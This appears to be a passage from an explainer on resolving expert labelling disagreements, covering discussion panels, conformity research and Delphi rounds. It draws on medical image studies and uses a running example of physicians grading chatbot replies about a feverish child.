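Each expert first labels every item alone, as for a vote. If they all agree on an item, it keeps the label they gave it, and if not, they discuss it. Duggan and colleagues had three radiologists take turns with each disputed X-ray, in a new random order each round. Each radiologist saw the labels and comments the others had left, labelled the image again and added a comment. The panel stopped after two rounds, or earlier if its members agreed on every finding, including details such as location and severity. A majority vote decided anything still in dispute.

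If one physician points out the wrong dose in the fever reply, the other two can check the packet and change their labels, and the discussion ends after one round. If the dispute is about sending the child to an emergency department, two rounds may pass without anyone changing their label. The fallback vote then gives the same label as an initial vote would have, although each physician has judged the reply three times.

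Stopping rules vary. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three retina specialists continued until they agreed unanimously on an image or had reviewed it 15 times, five times each. A higher limit settles more cases, though some experts may just give in, as the next section explains. It also requires more readings. The specialists had initially split on 170 of 499 images, or 34%. If a three-person panel spent two full rounds on that share of its images, it would average 3 + 0.34 × 6, or about five, readings per image, compared with three for a vote.

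Each round gives an expert both the others' reasons and a second look at the item. A radiologist who was tired the first time might find the fracture the second time without reading any comments. A project could measure the effect of looking again by asking some experts to do so without showing them anything new. Duggan and colleagues had no such group, so some of the corrections in their study may come from the second look rather than the discussion.

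### Live meetings and anonymous comments

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tried several formats with sleep technologists, who assign each 30 seconds of a night's recording to one of five stages of sleep or waking. First, three technologists met in front of a shared screen and discussed disputed cases for 106 minutes. They talked mostly about the labelling guidelines and the features of the recording, but jokes about a colleague's grading style sometimes distracted them, and the group sometimes favoured whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. A one-hour video call with a moderator had similar problems, and scheduling several experts at once was too difficult for a large study.

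The researchers then built a website where technologists reviewed the disputed cases one person at a time, under pseudonyms. In a pilot, most comments were one or two sentences long and concerned specific rules, and few were personal. But early tests suggested that some people relabelled cases without reading the earlier comments, so the researchers set the discussion to open automatically.

Live meetings had advantages. Some disagreements ended as soon as somebody changed how the screen displayed the signal. On the video call, the technologists could also draw on the recording to show where a feature began. Written discussion loses these advantages unless the software lets experts mark the item and see it displayed as their colleagues saw it. Anonymity also has limits, because experts can still see how many of their colleagues disagree.

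For images of the retina, written discussion appears to produce nearly the same labels as a meeting. According to the abstract of *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 images. One panel met in person, two exchanged written comments, and two exchanged comments using a rubric based on specific features of the image.

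The researchers compared each written panel's grades with those of the panel that met, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Kappa was 0.948 and 0.943 for the panels without the rubric, and 0.921 and 0.963 for those with it. These figures include images on which the specialists agreed from the start, so agreement was probably high before any discussion. Panels with the rubric needed fewer rounds.

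### Three specialists scored against their own consensus

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade this damage from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs separately, then met and discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed. The researchers treated the agreed grades as correct. The table shows how well the specialists' first grades matched the agreed grades on 1,813 photographs, counting moderate or worse disease as positive. It also includes results for three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion.

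| Who graded | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The majority of specialists had graded 185 of the 210 photographs that the consensus graded as moderate or worse retinopathy the same way. In 22 of the other 25, the majority had seen no retinopathy, so one specialist must have persuaded the other two. Over the whole set, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16.

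These numbers measure how often discussion changed the label, but not how often the change was right. The consensus is defined as correct, so every change counts as a correction. Suppose the specialists were wrong to raise 10 of the 25 photographs. There would be 200 true cases, and the vote would have caught 185 of them, or 92.5%. The discussion would have added 10 false alarms, but the published table would be the same.

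As with arbitration, any damage that all three specialists missed stayed labelled as healthy in the reference, because they discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. The specialists also have an advantage over the ophthalmologists, because their first grades helped determine the consensus.

Krause and colleagues also took the majority vote of all six doctors, which caught 178 of the 210 cases, fewer than the specialists' majority alone. This result would be expected if the damage was real but easy to overlook, or if the specialists had talked one another into seeing damage that wasn't there.

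### The errors that discussion caught

One retina specialist reviewed all 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the specialists' consensus, and gave a likely reason for each difference.

| Likely reason | Consensus grade higher | Consensus grade lower |
|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 63 | 6 |
| Real damage or an image artifact | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 16 | 14 |
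| Extent of the damage | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 5 | 5 |

Missed microaneurysms, the largest group, are mostly slips that one attentive colleague can correct by pointing to the spot. Discussion also helped with artifacts, because dust and lens faults often leave similar marks on many photographs. The specialists could learn from one another to recognise these marks, which voting alone doesn't allow.

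When graders disagree about whether a lesion is a haemorrhage or a microaneurysm, they are disagreeing about categories. If the photograph shows nothing else, their answer decides whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. Disagreement about the extent of the damage is closer to a dispute about thresholds.

However, the table compares a vote by one group of doctors with a discussion by a more specialised group. The specialists' own majority differed from their consensus on only 113 photographs, so at least 80 of the 193 differences would have disappeared if they had voted instead of discussing.

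### Discussed labels in tuning and testing a model

Krause and colleagues used discussed labels to improve a model that grades these photographs. Discussing all 1.67 million training photographs would have been far too expensive, so they trained the model on ordinary grades. They used a separate set of 3,737 photographs with consensus grades, equal to 0.22% of the training set, to choose settings such as the learning rate, input image size and network design.

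This uses experts' time efficiently, because each choice affects the whole model. Krause and colleagues credit the small set with a substantial improvement in performance. But their new model also had more training photographs, larger input images and a newer network, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from discussion. Measuring that would require making the choices again with majority-vote labels and comparing the two resulting models.

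The effect on testing is clearer, because the researchers scored the same models against both kinds of label. The table gives each model's AUC for moderate or worse disease. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive photograph higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Reference standard | Earlier model | Earlier model with larger images | Full new model |
|---|---|---|---|
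| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The models rank in the same order against both references, so a developer would have chosen the new model with either one. The choice of reference mattered more when the models also had to detect mild disease. On that task, larger images raised AUC by only about 0.01 against the majority vote, but by about 0.03 (from 0.952 to 0.984) against the consensus. A developer using the majority vote might have decided that larger images were not worth the extra computing.

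Missed microaneurysms probably explain this. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less in the smaller images, compared with almost seven in the larger ones. If two specialists overlook one, the majority vote labels the photograph healthy, and a model that can now detect the microaneurysm appears to raise a false alarm. Scores against the consensus also had narrower confidence intervals, which made it easier to tell whether a change had helped.

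### Two panels and the same chest X-rays

Duggan and colleagues provide a stronger test, because they compared two separate panels instead of measuring one panel against its own conclusions. They divided nine radiologists into a group of four and a group of five, then randomly drew a panel of three from each group for each of 1,100 chest X-rays. The two panels never communicated. If discussion removes errors, the panels should agree more after their separate discussions than before.

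The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for six findings. The first column of figures compares one radiologist from each group, and the others compare the two panels.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any positive | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
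| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting improved on single readers for every finding, and for all but oedema this gain was larger than the one discussion then added. Discussion made a clear difference for fractures and oedema. The changes for an enlarged heart and airspace opacity were so small that they could be noise, and agreement on nodules fell slightly after discussion.

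Discussion improved the fracture labels because radiologists who hadn't marked a fracture had mostly overlooked it. In one case, readers missed a break in the second rib and quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. The panel whose decisions the researchers traced in detail marked every disputed fracture as present. For fractures, then, discussion was a labor-intensive way of applying the "any positive" rule, which gave almost the same alpha without any second readings.

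Disputes about thresholds lasted longer. When discussing oedema, the radiologists could see the same faint markings and still disagree about whether they were significant. The researchers had tried to reduce this problem by counting only moderate or worse oedema. Most of the disputes the panels settled ended with "absent", and one panel withdrew 33 of its 116 initial positives. Agreement between the panels rose to 0.44, which is still low. On one image, the radiologists within each panel disagreed strongly and never reached agreement.

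A measurement can sometimes end such a dispute. Most of one panel had judged a heart to be normal, but the dissenting radiologist measured its width against the width of the chest and convinced the others. If the panel had only voted, the others would not have seen that measurement. But it would have been just as useful in the first round, so a project could require it from every reader then and avoid the discussion.

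Disputes over airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, were mainly about which category to use. On 51 images, one panel's members were divided between opacity and oedema. After discussion, they labelled 20 as opacity, 11 as oedema, 15 as both and five as neither. However, agreement between the two panels was no better after discussion than before. Each panel may have settled on its own way of sorting these images, which would raise agreement within the panel but not between panels.

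The result for nodules is partly due to how the researchers scored uncertain answers. Radiologists could answer "hedge" for this finding, and the analysis counted a hedge as "present". The second panel tended to hedge on possible nodules where it might have said "absent", so those hedges counted as disagreements with the first panel.

For pneumothorax, discussion did not change alpha. In one case, some readers saw air at the top of the left lung and others did not. After discussion, one panel labelled the image positive and the other negative. Anyone who saw only one panel's label would have had no reason to doubt it.

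### More positives, and still no outside truth

After discussion, both panels reported more positives for every finding except oedema. In the first panel, the increase ranged from 8% to 66%, while oedema fell by 6%. Positives should increase when colleagues point out things that others overlooked. But when one reader names a fracture, the others might also start to see one in an ambiguous line. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a positive is a real finding or a suggestion that two colleagues accepted.

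Like kappa, alpha rises when the rarer answer becomes more common, even if the number of disagreements stays the same. Suppose two panels disagree on 40 of 1,000 images both before and after discussion, but the share of positive labels grows from 5% to 7%. Alpha then rises from about 0.58 to 0.69. A project should therefore report both alpha and the number of images on which the panels disagree.

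The second panel was also more inclined to label a finding "present". After discussion, it labelled between 25 and 66 more images positive than the first panel did for every finding except fractures. Discussion can bring three colleagues to a common threshold, but two panels that never meet need the same written rule to share one.

Krause and colleagues found that discussion often changes a majority label, and Duggan and colleagues found that these changes sometimes make labels more reproducible. Neither study can show that the new labels are more accurate, because the first relied entirely on the specialists' consensus and the second had no CT scans to confirm what the radiologists saw on the X-rays. Still, the new labels seem very likely to be more accurate where discussion corrected a simple oversight, such as the broken rib.

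Some evidence that discussion makes labels more accurate comes from tasks with known answers. In their sleep study, Schaekermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Drapeau and colleagues in which online workers judged how things mentioned in a text were related. Workers who exchanged written arguments were more accurate than computational methods of combining labels. Chen and colleagues later improved accuracy further by letting workers talk in real time. These were crowd workers, though, and experts with firm professional opinions may respond differently to argument.

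### How discussion rewrites the guideline

When experts argue about a difficult case, they often find that the guideline doesn't cover it, and they have to decide what the rule should be. Krause and colleagues' three specialists started with an established grading scale but disagreed about where one grade ended and the next began. For instance, the scale did not make clear whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Once the specialists had agreed on more precise definitions, many of their disagreements disappeared. They said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors typically do in practice.

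The specialists also discovered that they had been using different rules for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. They looked for deposits called hard exudates. The protocol counted only those within one disc diameter (the width of the optic disc) of the centre, but some specialists had counted any within two. They then reassessed every photograph that might be affected, and the researchers excluded the specialists' first grades for this condition from the analysis. If the specialists had only voted, part of the reference standard would have followed the wrong rule without anyone knowing.

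Changing a rule can still cause problems if the new rule isn't applied to all the data. The photographs used to tune the model were labelled under the two-diameter rule, while those used to test it were labelled under the one-diameter rule. In the test, the model flagged 97 photographs that the consensus called negative, while the ophthalmologists' majority vote flagged 17. The researchers had set the model to miss as few cases as possible, which would also cause false alarms, but the wider rule in the tuning set may have contributed.

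*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that first separates uncertainty due to disagreement from uncertainty due to ambiguity. People discuss the items they disagree on to produce new guidelines, while ambiguous items receive more context. For the fever reply, the physicians would discuss whether small citation errors count, and the project would look up how long the child had been ill.

The sleep researchers translated the guideline into 36 rules, each linking features of the recording to a stage of sleep. Technologists had to cite at least one rule whenever they labelled a disputed case again during discussion. They also recorded how far they thought each condition in the rule was met, and could add a comment if no rule fitted. This makes it easier to see whether two people disagree about what the recording shows or about what the rule requires.

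Discussing even a small sample can therefore be worthwhile, because the rules the panel agrees on can guide labels for items it never discusses. The project team should write down each new rule, relabel any earlier items it affects, and give the rule to later labellers. The team can then test the rule by giving it to a panel that took no part in the discussion. If that panel cannot reproduce the labels, the first panel probably relied on an understanding it never wrote down.

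New rules can also hide legitimate disagreement. Suppose the three physicians agree, for the sake of consistency, that an unnecessary trip to the emergency department does not count as a medical error. The third physician may apply this rule to the next hundred replies while still thinking it wrong. All three then give matching labels, so no case goes to discussion and the data contain no sign of the objection. Recording the objection alongside the rule would let a later project choose differently.

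### Whether other graders learn from the arguments

Panels of specialists are expensive, but their written comments remain available. In the 2020 study, Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether less specialised graders could learn from these comments. The team selected 36 pairs of images from the 170 on which the retina specialists had split. The images in each pair had the same final labels and had caused disagreement for the same reason, such as a sign visible only with a particular filter. One image from each pair went into a training set and the other into a test set.

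Ten eye-care professionals labelled the training images for four conditions, then reviewed the cases where they had differed from the specialists' consensus. One group saw only the correct labels, while the other also read the specialists' anonymous comments. Everyone then labelled the test images.

| Result | Labels only | Labels and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that they understood the specialists' reasons | 17.5% of reviews | 49.1% of reviews |
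| Intended to change how they graded | 40.8% of reviews | 55.3% of reviews |
| Change in accuracy on retinal artery occlusion | +1.7 points | +10.6 points |

The comments clearly helped people understand the specialists' reasons, but the evidence that they improved labels is weaker. Accuracy rose significantly more with comments than without them for only one of the four conditions, retinal artery occlusion (a blocked artery in the retina). The group that read the comments went from 83% to 93% on it and did not improve on the other three. If the comments had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Accuracy was again measured against the three specialists' own consensus, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with them.

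Some comments were more useful than others. Graders gave mixed ratings to two discussions, one full of vague and uncertain language and the other just a single remark. Specialists might take more care to name the feature they saw and explain why it matters if they know that others will learn from their comments.

People who read the comments were less confident about the test images than the other group, and found them harder. Schaekermann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the comments showed how difficult the cases were, whereas a list of correct labels makes every case look settled. If so, the lower confidence was reasonable, because the specialists had disagreed about every image in the study.

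Understanding the specialists' reasons did not make graders noticeably more likely to agree with them. One grader thought a change in the blood vessels was less prominent than the specialists had claimed, but could see why they might have judged it that way, and planned to look for it more closely in future. The survey let graders say that they disagreed with the consensus but found it reasonable, and most labelling projects could easily offer their panels the same option.

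## Why panel members change their answers

Suppose two physicians mark the fever reply "no error" and the third flags it because it sends the child to an emergency department that night. After a discussion, the third switches to "no error", and the project records the panel as unanimous. The table lists five possible reasons for the switch.

| Route to agreement | What happened in the discussion | How the third physician would judge a similar reply alone |
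|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A colleague pointed out that the child was hard to wake, which the third physician had missed | Still an error, unless that child is also hard to wake |
| Better argument | A colleague argued that a chatbot cannot examine a child, so it should be more cautious than a doctor | No error |
| Deference to status | One of the other two runs a children's ward | Probably an error |
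| Pressure to conform | The third physician disliked being the odd one out | Probably an error |
| Fatigue | It was the fortieth disputed reply of the day | Probably an error |

Every row has the same final label and the same three matching votes, so neither shows why someone changed their answer. Comments help a little, but a physician who gave in because they were tired can write "fair point" just as a convinced one can, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

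How a panel reaches agreement affects how much to trust its label. Suppose three physicians judge whether replies contain errors, half of the replies do, and each physician is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A label chosen by two votes to one is then correct 80% of the time, and a label chosen by all three is correct 98.5% of the time. If the third physician simply gave in to the other two, the label looks unanimous but is still correct only 80% of the time.

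### Agreeing with a majority that is wrong

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch used an easy task to test pressure to conform. People in a group said aloud which of three lines matched another line in length. All but one were working for Asch, and on some trials they gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials. It also cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%.

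Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 202 students, each facing five actors. The students were wrong 33% of the time when the actors were wrong, and almost never when the actors were right. Paying one franc for each correct answer reduced the error rate to 25%. Most answers were still correct, but a substantial minority of people gave answers that contradicted what they saw.

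The same students then answered five political questions. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students said so too, but only 29% did when the actors said the opposite. Across the five questions, the actors shifted the students' answers by an average of 38 percentage points. Deciding whether a chatbot should send a feverish child to hospital is more like answering these questions than judging the lines. However, Franzen and Mader point out that the students may rarely have thought about the political questions before, whereas a physician may have held a view on emergency visits for years.

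People can conform even when nobody knows who they are. Franzen and Mader describe an early study by Crutchfield in which participants answered anonymously. Of 40 people who answered without seeing a group's opinion, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 50 people who believed the rest of their group had agreed, 58% agreed.

### Discussing what everybody already knows

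A panel can also agree on the wrong label without any pressure, because nobody mentions the deciding fact. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, most groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, so that nobody had seen them all, most groups chose someone else. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, but they did not pool them in discussion.

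Panels tend to discuss facts that several members know, partly because more people can bring them up. Suppose each of three physicians independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know will come up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. If only one physician has noticed a wrong dosing interval, the panel may spend its time on guidelines that everybody has read.

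A project can reduce this problem by having each expert write down everything they noticed before the discussion starts. The others should see these notes even when the writer voted with the majority, because that person may also know something useful.

### Estimates that converge without improving

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) let people see one another's answers but not discuss them. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times, earning money for being close to the truth. Between answers, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the condition.

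Students who saw the others' answers moved closer together, but their groups' combined estimates did not become significantly more accurate. A simple identity, in which each term is a squared distance, shows how this can happen:

average individual error = error of the group's mean + spread around that mean

Suppose 10 of 100 replies contain errors, and three physicians estimate the number at 4, 6 and 14. Their mean is 8, which has a squared error of 4. The individual estimates have a variance of 18.7 and an average squared error of 22.7. After seeing one another's estimates, the physicians revise them to 7, 8 and 9. The average squared error of the individual estimates falls to 4.7, but the mean is still 8, so the revision doesn't help a project that uses the mean. The range has also narrowed from 4–14 to 7–9, which no longer includes the true answer of 10.

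Lorenz and colleagues observed this narrowing too. Under social influence, the truth moved from the middle of the group's estimates towards the edge. The students also became more confident than those who saw nothing, but their groups were no more accurate. These effects were weaker on easier questions and among people who were surer of their answers. In the mathematical model of this experiment in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), whether social influence helps or harms depends on how varied and how accurate the group's initial opinions are.

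### Several small discussions

Results are better when people can give reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone privately answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer. Finally, everyone privately answered all eight again.

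The researchers analysed the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. This advantage appeared only when the researchers combined at least three groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten first answers.

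This happened because discussion made answers within a group more alike but increased the differences between groups. Each group could drift in its own direction, and averaging across groups cancelled some of the drift. Even with the private second answers, averaging those of people who had been in separate discussions gave 26% less error than averaging those of the same number of people who had shared a discussion.

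On the four questions that nobody discussed, answering a second time helped little. Averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced error by less than 3%. In a follow-up, 100 students rated the ways their groups had reached agreement, and sharing arguments scored highest, at 7.7 out of 10. These ratings are self-reports, but they are consistent with the finding that none of seven simple rules for combining the first answers, such as following the most confident person, matched the groups' accuracy.

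A project with nine experts might therefore do better to split them into three separate panels of three and take the majority of the panels' labels than to hold one long meeting of nine. The experiment did not test this with yes-or-no labels, however, and errors on those are less likely to cancel out than errors above and below a true number.

### Crowd workers who could call a case irresolvable

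Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied discussion of labels instead of numbers. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers judged whether a product review was sarcastic, which is partly a matter of taste. In the other, they judged whether a sentence stated that a given person had lived or died in a given place. The second task had written definitions and, for 25 of its 40 sentences, known answers.

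The researchers formed groups of three with one dissenter each. Members chatted under pseudonyms in two rounds and could highlight parts of the text. Each member then gave a final answer without seeing the others', and could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label.

Two smaller groups of workers had no discussion, which helps to separate persuasion from other causes. One group of 24 only reconsidered their answers, and another group of 26 saw who had agreed and disagreed with them. On the sentences with known answers, workers who talked became significantly more accurate, while the other two groups did not. The reasons people gave one another therefore seem to have mattered more than reconsidering or seeing who agreed. With so few people in the comparison groups, a small effect of either could have gone unnoticed.

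Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed their disagreement on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or the subjective nature of the case. But members chose these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because the discussion was not leading to agreement. Groups that did agree were more likely to be wrong when members thought the case needed more expertise than they had.

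Groups that had lost a member and were split one to one reached agreement more often than groups split two to one. This is some evidence against pressure from being outnumbered, which should have made lone dissenters give in quickly, though three people also have more to coordinate than two. Surprisingly, groups whose members all wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and those that did agree were less likely to be right. So a person who dominates the discussion isn't necessarily bullying the others, and may write more because they have read the definition.

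The researchers also tested for *groupthink*, in which members fall in with the majority. Among 136 groups that had started split two to one, they found no significant difference between the number that ended with the majority's answer and the number that did not. They concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the second number included both groups that the dissenter had won over and groups that never agreed. If 68 groups had followed the majority, for example, the test would have given the same result whether 8 or 60 of the other 68 had followed the dissenter.

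The payment may also have encouraged agreement. Workers could earn an extra 50 cents on a case if everyone in the group chose the correct answer. A worker who expected the other two to vote "sarcastic" could earn that bonus only by voting "sarcastic" too.

### How far these results apply to experts

Most participants in these experiments were students, members of an audience or online workers, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to medical panels. Asch's participants faced a unanimous group of strangers, whereas a dissenting physician on a panel of three faces only two people. Experts also know more about the subject and are often surer of their answers, and Lorenz and colleagues found weaker effects among people who were sure.

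Other differences could make experts more likely to conform. Colleagues know one another's rank and may have to keep working together. Panels also discuss the difficult items. Franzen and Mader cite a small experiment by Baron and colleagues in which paying people for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. Following others is a reasonable strategy for people who are unsure and want to be right, so conscientious experts may be quite willing to follow colleagues on a blurred image.

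In Cooper and colleagues' breast-screening study, professional second readers disagreed less often with a first reader's decision to recall a woman when they could see that decision, perhaps partly because they were copying it.

### Thirty-six sleep technologists

In their 2019 sleep study, Schaekermann and colleagues tracked in much more detail how experts changed their minds. They recruited 36 technologists and randomly divided them into 12 panels of three. Each panel labelled one patient's night of sleep in 30-second windows, for a total of 10,349 windows across all panels. Members of the same panel did not all agree on 4,543 of these windows (44%).

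Dominant members had swayed some of the earlier live meetings, so the technologists reviewed disputed windows online under pseudonyms and cited a guideline rule for each new label. They took turns, and each did one review. After these three rounds, 1,667 of the disputed windows (37%) remained unresolved, but the share of all windows with a unanimous label had risen from 56% to 84%.

Pseudonyms hid each person's status, but the first reviewer could see how many votes each answer had before anyone had written a reason. If that reviewer was the only dissenter and switched, the panel agreed without anyone offering an argument. The first reviewer also had no second turn to respond to what the others wrote.

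Fatigue may also have played a part. The average panel had about 860 windows to label and then about 380 disputed ones to review. The researchers estimated three hours of work per person, which allows less than nine seconds per judgement, including the time to choose rules. Routine windows take very little time, but someone facing hundreds of disputed ones has reason to accept the answer that already has two votes.

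The study had no control group that reviewed the disputed windows without seeing the votes and reasons, so its results don't show how many of the 2,876 resolved cases would have changed after a second look alone.

The researchers did examine how resolved windows differed from unresolved ones. The table converts some of their results into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a disagreement remaining unresolved were twice as high, with the other listed factors held constant.

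| Factor | Odds ratio for staying unresolved |
|---|---|
| Panel members differed in years of experience | 1.8 |
| Panel members worked in different places | 1.6 |
| Panel members held different credentials | 0.4 |
| Some used a frequency filter and others did not | 2.3 |
| Patient had Parkinson's disease (compared with healthy) | 2.5 |
| Signal changed more within the window | 1.7 |
| Some cited brief arousals and others did not | 6.6 |
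| Some cited slow-wave activity and others did not | 167 |

The filter result supports Schaekermann and colleagues' suggestion that experts should be able to view the data with a colleague's settings, because discussion won't help two experts who don't realise they are seeing the data displayed differently.

The results about panel members are less certain. Each panel had one mix of experience and credentials and saw only one patient, so despite the 4,543 windows, there are only 12 panels to compare. Panels with mixed credentials may have agreed more because less qualified members gave way, because better qualified members explained their views well, or by chance.

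Disputes about features of the recording were the strongest predictors of lasting disagreement, and the researchers conclude that they best explain it. However, the very large ratio is partly a result of two technologists having chosen different labels. Slow-wave activity is the main sign of deep sleep, so a technologist who labels a window as deep sleep will usually cite it, and one who chooses another stage usually won't. The project can still use the cited features to identify which part of the guideline to clarify.

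Discussion also changed results that affect treatment. The share of sleep labelled as REM, the stage associated with vivid dreams, fell significantly, with changes for individual patients ranging from −7.5% to +1.4%. The technologists said they trusted the revised records more than their first versions, though one said, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective." But Lorenz and colleagues' students also became more confident as they converged, and the sleep study had no outside truth to check the new labels against.

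### Tests that separate persuasion from pressure

*Private answers after the discussion* are the easiest way to test whether experts believe the labels they gave in front of the panel. Each expert gives a final label that the others will never see, and the project compares it with the public one. If the third physician says "no error" in the meeting and "error" in private, the agreement was only public. The project has to collect these answers before announcing the panel's decision, and should not reward experts for matching one another. Matching answers don't show that an expert was persuaded by reasons, because someone who trusts a senior colleague's judgement may sincerely adopt it without hearing any.

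A project can detect that by showing some experts the arguments without names or vote counts, and showing others only the votes. If experts switch just as often when they see only the votes, the arguments probably have little effect. Schaekermann and colleagues' comparison groups of crowd workers were a small version of this test.

A *delayed blind repeat* checks whether a change lasts. Weeks later, each expert judges the same item again, alone and without the earlier votes or comments. Someone who accepted an argument should usually keep the new answer, while someone who was tired or gave in is more likely to return to the old one. Experts are also inconsistent without any discussion, so the project needs repeat judgements on similar items that nobody discussed. Suppose physicians changed their answers on 50 replies during discussion and later went back on 20 of them. If they also reversed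 themselves on 15 of 50 similar replies that nobody had discussed, only about five of the 20 reversals need an explanation beyond ordinary inconsistency, such as false agreement.

Some experts will remember the discussion, so it helps to include new items that raise the same issue. A physician who has accepted the argument about cautious chatbots should apply it to a child with a different illness. New evidence about one child should not affect answers about another, so the new items also help show whether a physician was persuaded by that evidence or by the general argument.

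A *second panel* shows whether the result depends on who the members are. If an argument is good, other experts should often find it or accept it. If one forceful member decided the first panel's labels, a panel without that person may decide differently. In Duggan and colleagues' X-ray study, separate discussions clearly brought two panels closer together on fractures but not on a collapsed lung. Agreement between panels doesn't prove that members were persuaded, because the majority in each panel may have pushed the others towards the same answer.

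The most informative test uses items with known answers to compare changes towards the majority with changes towards a correct minority. Suppose panels split two to one on 100 such items, and the majority is right on 70 of them. The table shows invented results for two panels that both end up unanimous on every item.

| Procedure | Correct where the majority was right (of 70) | Correct where the minority was right (of 30) | Total correct |
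|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Panel that usually follows the better argument | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Panel that usually follows the larger side | 69 | 2 | 71 |

Even the panel that follows good arguments ends with the majority's answer on 72 of the 100 items, because the majority is usually right. Counting moves towards the majority is therefore not enough to tell whether members followed the arguments or the majority. A project needs a reasonable number of items on which the minority was right to tell the difference.

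On 22 eye photographs in Krause and colleagues' study, two specialists switched to the answer of a lone colleague who had disagreed with them. Pressure from the majority cannot explain these changes, but deference to a respected colleague could.

Questions of professional values, such as when a chatbot should recommend an emergency visit, have no set of known answers, but the private answer and the delayed repeat still work as checks. If the third physician goes back to "error" whenever the others are absent, the panel never really agreed, and the original two-to-one split describes its opinion better than the unanimous label.

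## Delphi rounds

Delphi rounds use private answers and anonymous summaries so that experts don't know who holds which view. Much of what makes a discussed label hard to trust, such as deference to a senior colleague, depends on knowing this.

Researchers at RAND devised the Delphi method around 1950 for the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360. The work stayed secret for about ten years. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the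 Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method's aim as finding the most reliable consensus among experts.

The highest answer fell from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody has been able to check whether the final range was right. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions also converged markedly in most of RAND's later experiments. A project should therefore expect almost any Delphi panel to converge and, as with the Zurich students' estimates, should not take convergence as a sign of accuracy.

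### From the first questionnaire to the last

Suppose a team is writing a rubric (a list of criteria) for grading chatbot replies to parents. One proposed criterion is "Sending a feverish child to an emergency department as a precaution is acceptable." Nine physicians will rate their agreement with it from 1 to 9.

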